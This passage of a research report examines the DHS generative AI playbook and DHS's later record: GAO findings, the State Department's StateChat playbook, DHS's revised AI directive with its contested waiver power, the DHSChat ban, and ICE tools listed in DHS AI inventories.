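Like Alston & Bird, the law firm Faegre Drinker recommended the playbook to companies. In *DHS Playbook for Public Sector GenAI Deployment* (March 2025), the firm called the recommendations "relevant and helpful" but warned that the Trump administration might change the playbook, which was written under Biden. Law firms publish such posts partly to attract clients, and neither firm named a company that had followed the advice.

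None of the accounts found independently assesses the playbook, directly criticizes it or names an agency that reports using it. The closest evidence on its use is in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Twelve agencies told GAO what guidance informed their generative AI policies. GAO's examples include a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, GAO's own accountability framework and a primer from the Congressional Research Service. The playbook is not among them, although DHS was one of the 12 agencies.

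That is only weak evidence that agencies ignored the playbook. GAO gave examples rather than a full list, and it had started its work seven months before the playbook came out. It also did not ask states, counties or cities, whose leaders Mayorkas had particularly wanted to help. A city could have copied the playbook's template for pilot proposals without reporting it.

### The State Department's playbook

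In July 2026 the State Department published a generative AI playbook for federal agencies. It uses StateChat, the department's internal chatbot for sensitive but unclassified information, as its case study. Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026) mentions that DHS had published a playbook first, but none of the accounts found for this report indicate that State drew on it.

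The dates also make it unlikely that State borrowed much from DHS. A federal technology fund began investing in StateChat in May 2024, according to Smith's *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (2026). State deployed the chatbot that same year, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026), so it was already in use when DHS published its guide in January 2025. Both departments recommend small pilots, senior backing and regular feedback from users, but so do many guides to managing software projects.

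The two playbooks suit different readers. DHS tested separate tools for three jobs, while State built one chatbot for its whole workforce, on a platform that can also host other products. State's playbook divides the work into seven stages and estimates the length of each, starting with two to three years of groundwork on data and AI strategy. If the stages run one after another, they take between just under four years and about five and a half. A county that wants help drafting one kind of document would do better to start with DHS's advice on narrow pilots.

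The State Department published more evidence about its tool, StateChat, than DHS did about its pilots. Smith reports that StateChat grew from 150 early testers to 8,000 users in its second round of testing, and to more than 62,000 by June 2026. State surveyed users in August and September 2025, and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyse. Of the regular users, 90% reported saving time, and the average reported saving was 1.6 hours per week per task. Regular users who saved no time blamed the quality of the answers, the time they spent checking them and poor connections to other systems.

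These figures come from employees who chose to take part and estimated their own savings, a weakness of most such surveys. State acknowledged that the results do not support statistical inference. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helped pay for StateChat, was less cautious and projected that the chatbot would save nearly 2 million hours in 2026, worth $94 million. That is about 32 hours for each of 62,000 users, but the Fund also cites an average saving of two hours a week, or about 100 hours a year. The two figures may differ because the Fund counted only some users or tasks, but neither should be treated as a measured result.

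Even so, State published numbers that outsiders can question, along with the complaints of people the tool did not help.

### DHS's own rules

DHS's later record can show whether the department acted as the playbook advises, but not whether the playbook influenced anyone. A DHS office that tests a tool carefully may be following OMB's binding rules. If an office doesn't test carefully, its managers may have new priorities or may never have read the playbook. The critics quoted below were writing about DHS's AI policy or its inventory, and none discussed the playbook.

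After revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump ordered a new federal AI policy on 23 January 2025. OMB followed in April with memorandum M-25-21, which replaced the Biden-era rules for agencies. Faegre Drinker's warning about changing policy was reasonable, but many of the safeguards survived. Agencies still had to publish inventories of their AI uses and assess the effects of the riskiest ones before deployment. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a technology policy nonprofit, saw a "bipartisan consensus" on minimum safeguards, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

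DHS also had its own rules in Directive 139-08, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The directive contained the ban on relying solely on AI for enforcement decisions, and it barred improper large-scale surveillance and improper predictions of people's emotions or future behaviour. A revised version took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, found it mostly in line with the old one and reported that DHS had kept the surveillance ban with minimal changes.

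The main dispute is over a new provision that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. CDT's Tom Bowman objected that the officer could do this without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notice to Congress or the public, and with no end date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told Wilkinson. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the provision "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", though she acknowledged that a waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy.

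That condition offers some protection. Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer must write a risk assessment specific to the system before waiving a safeguard for a high-impact use. GAO explains that the officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. These duties should still apply when DHS waives one of OMB's safeguards. The critics' objection is strongest for rules that exist only in DHS's directive, because the duties may not apply to them.

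Some power to waive rules is defensible. After an earthquake, for example, FEMA might need a translation tool before the paperwork is finished. But that would justify only a waiver for one tool for a few weeks, with notice to the privacy office. The playbook advises agencies to include risk, compliance and oversight leaders in AI governance, and letting one official grant waivers alone goes against that advice. No reports were found of DHS using the new power.

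ICE says it follows the rules. In September 2026 it awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potential crime or fraud before it happens. A spokesperson told Wilkinson that ICE's use of AI was subject to "applicable governance, use-case documentation, and reporting requirements", and that its information office would check any AI in the contract against the revised directive.

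Other changes reflect the new administration's priorities. DHS removed or edited language about equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now has to ensure that it complies with them. The new duty is narrower, since a tool can comply with every existing privacy rule and still reduce people's privacy.

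The revision also directs DHS to share its custom code and models across government and to release AI code publicly as open-source software. Bowman said this "could be a real transparency gain if DHS follows through". Public release would also help the playbook's state and local readers, who could examine a DHS tool instead of relying on a description. Bowman worried that one component might adopt a model that another had reviewed for a different mission. For instance, privacy specialists might approve a search tool for child exploitation cases, and immigration officers might then use it to look for people to deport.

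### Chatbots and specialists

In May 2025, four months after publishing the playbook, DHS barred staff from using commercial chatbots in favour of DHSChat. Its October 2023 policy had let them use approved commercial tools, according to GAO. The department had launched DHSChat in December 2024 for roughly 19,000 headquarters employees and for pilot users in ten operating agencies (Boyce, 2024, *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*).

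The playbook does not rule out such a choice, since it tells agencies to weigh commercial and open models against their own needs. An internal chatbot gives a department more control over its data and one system to secure instead of several, but staff can no longer easily compare it with its competitors. If DHSChat falls behind, they may put up with worse answers or quietly use other chatbots on their own phones, where DHS has no control.

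The ban also did not remove commercial models from DHS. The department's January 2026 inventory listed Palantir tools at ICE that run on commercial LLMs and a résumé screening tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4. ICE has since planned an assistant that would give staff secure access to LLMs (Wilkinson, 2026, *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*), but its deployment date is unclear.

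The AI Corps grew to about 50 members, the number DHS had set out to hire. Boyce, its first director, left in April 2025, and other members also resigned. It is unclear from the accounts found how many remain or whether the Corps still operates as a team. In 2026 the Secret Service, which is part of DHS, began recruiting an initial ten members for a working group modelled on the Corps, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*.

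Alston & Bird's summary of the playbook's sixth step covers training and hiring but not retention. That is a serious gap for a project like HSI's, which depended on help from the AI Corps. If the specialists leave, the remaining staff may be able to use a tool but not test it, repair it or judge whether a newer model would do better.

### The inventories and ICE's tools

Biometric Update reports that DHS committed in the playbook to telling the public about its non-sensitive uses of generative AI through its AI use case inventory. In February 2025, the department's inspector general found that DHS had at first left 66 uses out of the inventory, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

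New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) examined the department's 2024 inventory, which listed 198 uses. The think tank called it an important improvement in transparency and praised DHS for asking harder questions than in earlier years. But in 90% of cases, DHS had not answered the questions about harmful effects, reducing disparities between groups and how people could appeal. Only 16% of the tools from contractors had performance information. New America also worried about cuts to the department's civil rights office, which had led the Responsible Use Group during the pilots.

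DHS continued the inventory, which had grown to 238 uses by January 2026. Nextgov found that 86 of them were in law enforcement, more than in any other field. ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year to 51. Two of its new tools use generative AI for work that resembles tasks in the playbook's pilots or raises the same risks.

ICE has used an LLM to process tips from the public since May 2025. The LLM writes a short English summary of each tip and recommends a category from a list that HSI uses for its cases, according to DHS's inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. DHS classifies the tool as not high-impact. Analysts see the summary before they review the details, which DHS expects will help them reach urgent cases sooner. But if the LLM puts a report of a child in danger in a less urgent category, an analyst may catch the mistake too late. The entry gives no error rate for the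 categories.

The other tool, ELITE, finds addresses in records such as warrants and lists of past arrests so that ICE's deportation officers can look for people there. Under OMB's rules, officials may decide that a use normally presumed to be high-impact does not meet the definition, as DHS did for ELITE. DHS's reasons, given in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, are that the tool only extracts addresses and puts them in a standard format, that officers check its output before acting, and that they base enforcement decisions on a full investigation.

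The review DHS describes fits the playbook's advice on human review, but it works as a safeguard only if officers compare every address with the original record. The entry does not show how often they do this or how many errors they find. FedScoop reports that Varoon Mathur, a former senior AI adviser at OMB, found it "jarring" to see how DHS had categorised the risks and how few measures it listed to reduce them.

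ELITE was one of 46 active uses that DHS had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. DHS listed another 51 as high-impact, and some were in use before their safeguards were ready. ICE was already using Mobile Fortify, a face and fingerprint matching app, before finishing an impact assessment or setting up a way for people to contest a result. Mobile Fortify is a different kind of tool from the playbook's pilots, but ICE did the reverse of planning safeguards before deployment.

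OMB had given agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet its minimum safeguards for high-impact uses or safely stop using the tools. DHS did not post its updated inventory until July. By then it had generally filled in the missing safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The late entries do not prove that DHS missed the April deadline, since an office may finish an assessment before anyone publishes it. But because they were late, as Anex-Ries pointed out, the public cannot tell what protections were in place between April and July.

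Some entries became less informative. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted what it had written about the risks. This appears to conflict with OMB's requirement, as GAO describes it, that agencies publish a summary of each such determination. ICE moved a licence plate reader that had been operating since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a tool from the minimum safeguards. It also deleted the reader's safeguard entries.

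The critics also found improvements. Bowman thought DHS deserved credit for revisiting the inventory within the year and called ICE's entry for a translation tool "what a good disclosure looks like", because it named the supplier, the risks and the steps to reduce them. The same entry showed that a tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. DHS also changed one airport screening tool's classification to high-impact, which Bowman saw as evidence that reclassification could work.

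ICE also retired two high-impact tools, the résumé screener and the Hurricane Score. Since 2019, ICE had used the Hurricane Score to rate immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases continued. DHS may have learned something valuable from these tools that could help other agencies, but it did not comment on the July changes when FedScoop asked.

It is also unclear what happened to the three pilots. GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*, a market research article, describes them as completed, which could mean that DHS adopted the tools, shelved them or simply reached the end of the trials. ICE's tip processor does some of the summarising that HSI wanted, but ICE bought it from Palantir, and the tool's inventory entry does not mention the pilot. The accounts found do not report whether USCIS trainees still practise with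 simulated refugees or whether FEMA still offers PARC to local governments.
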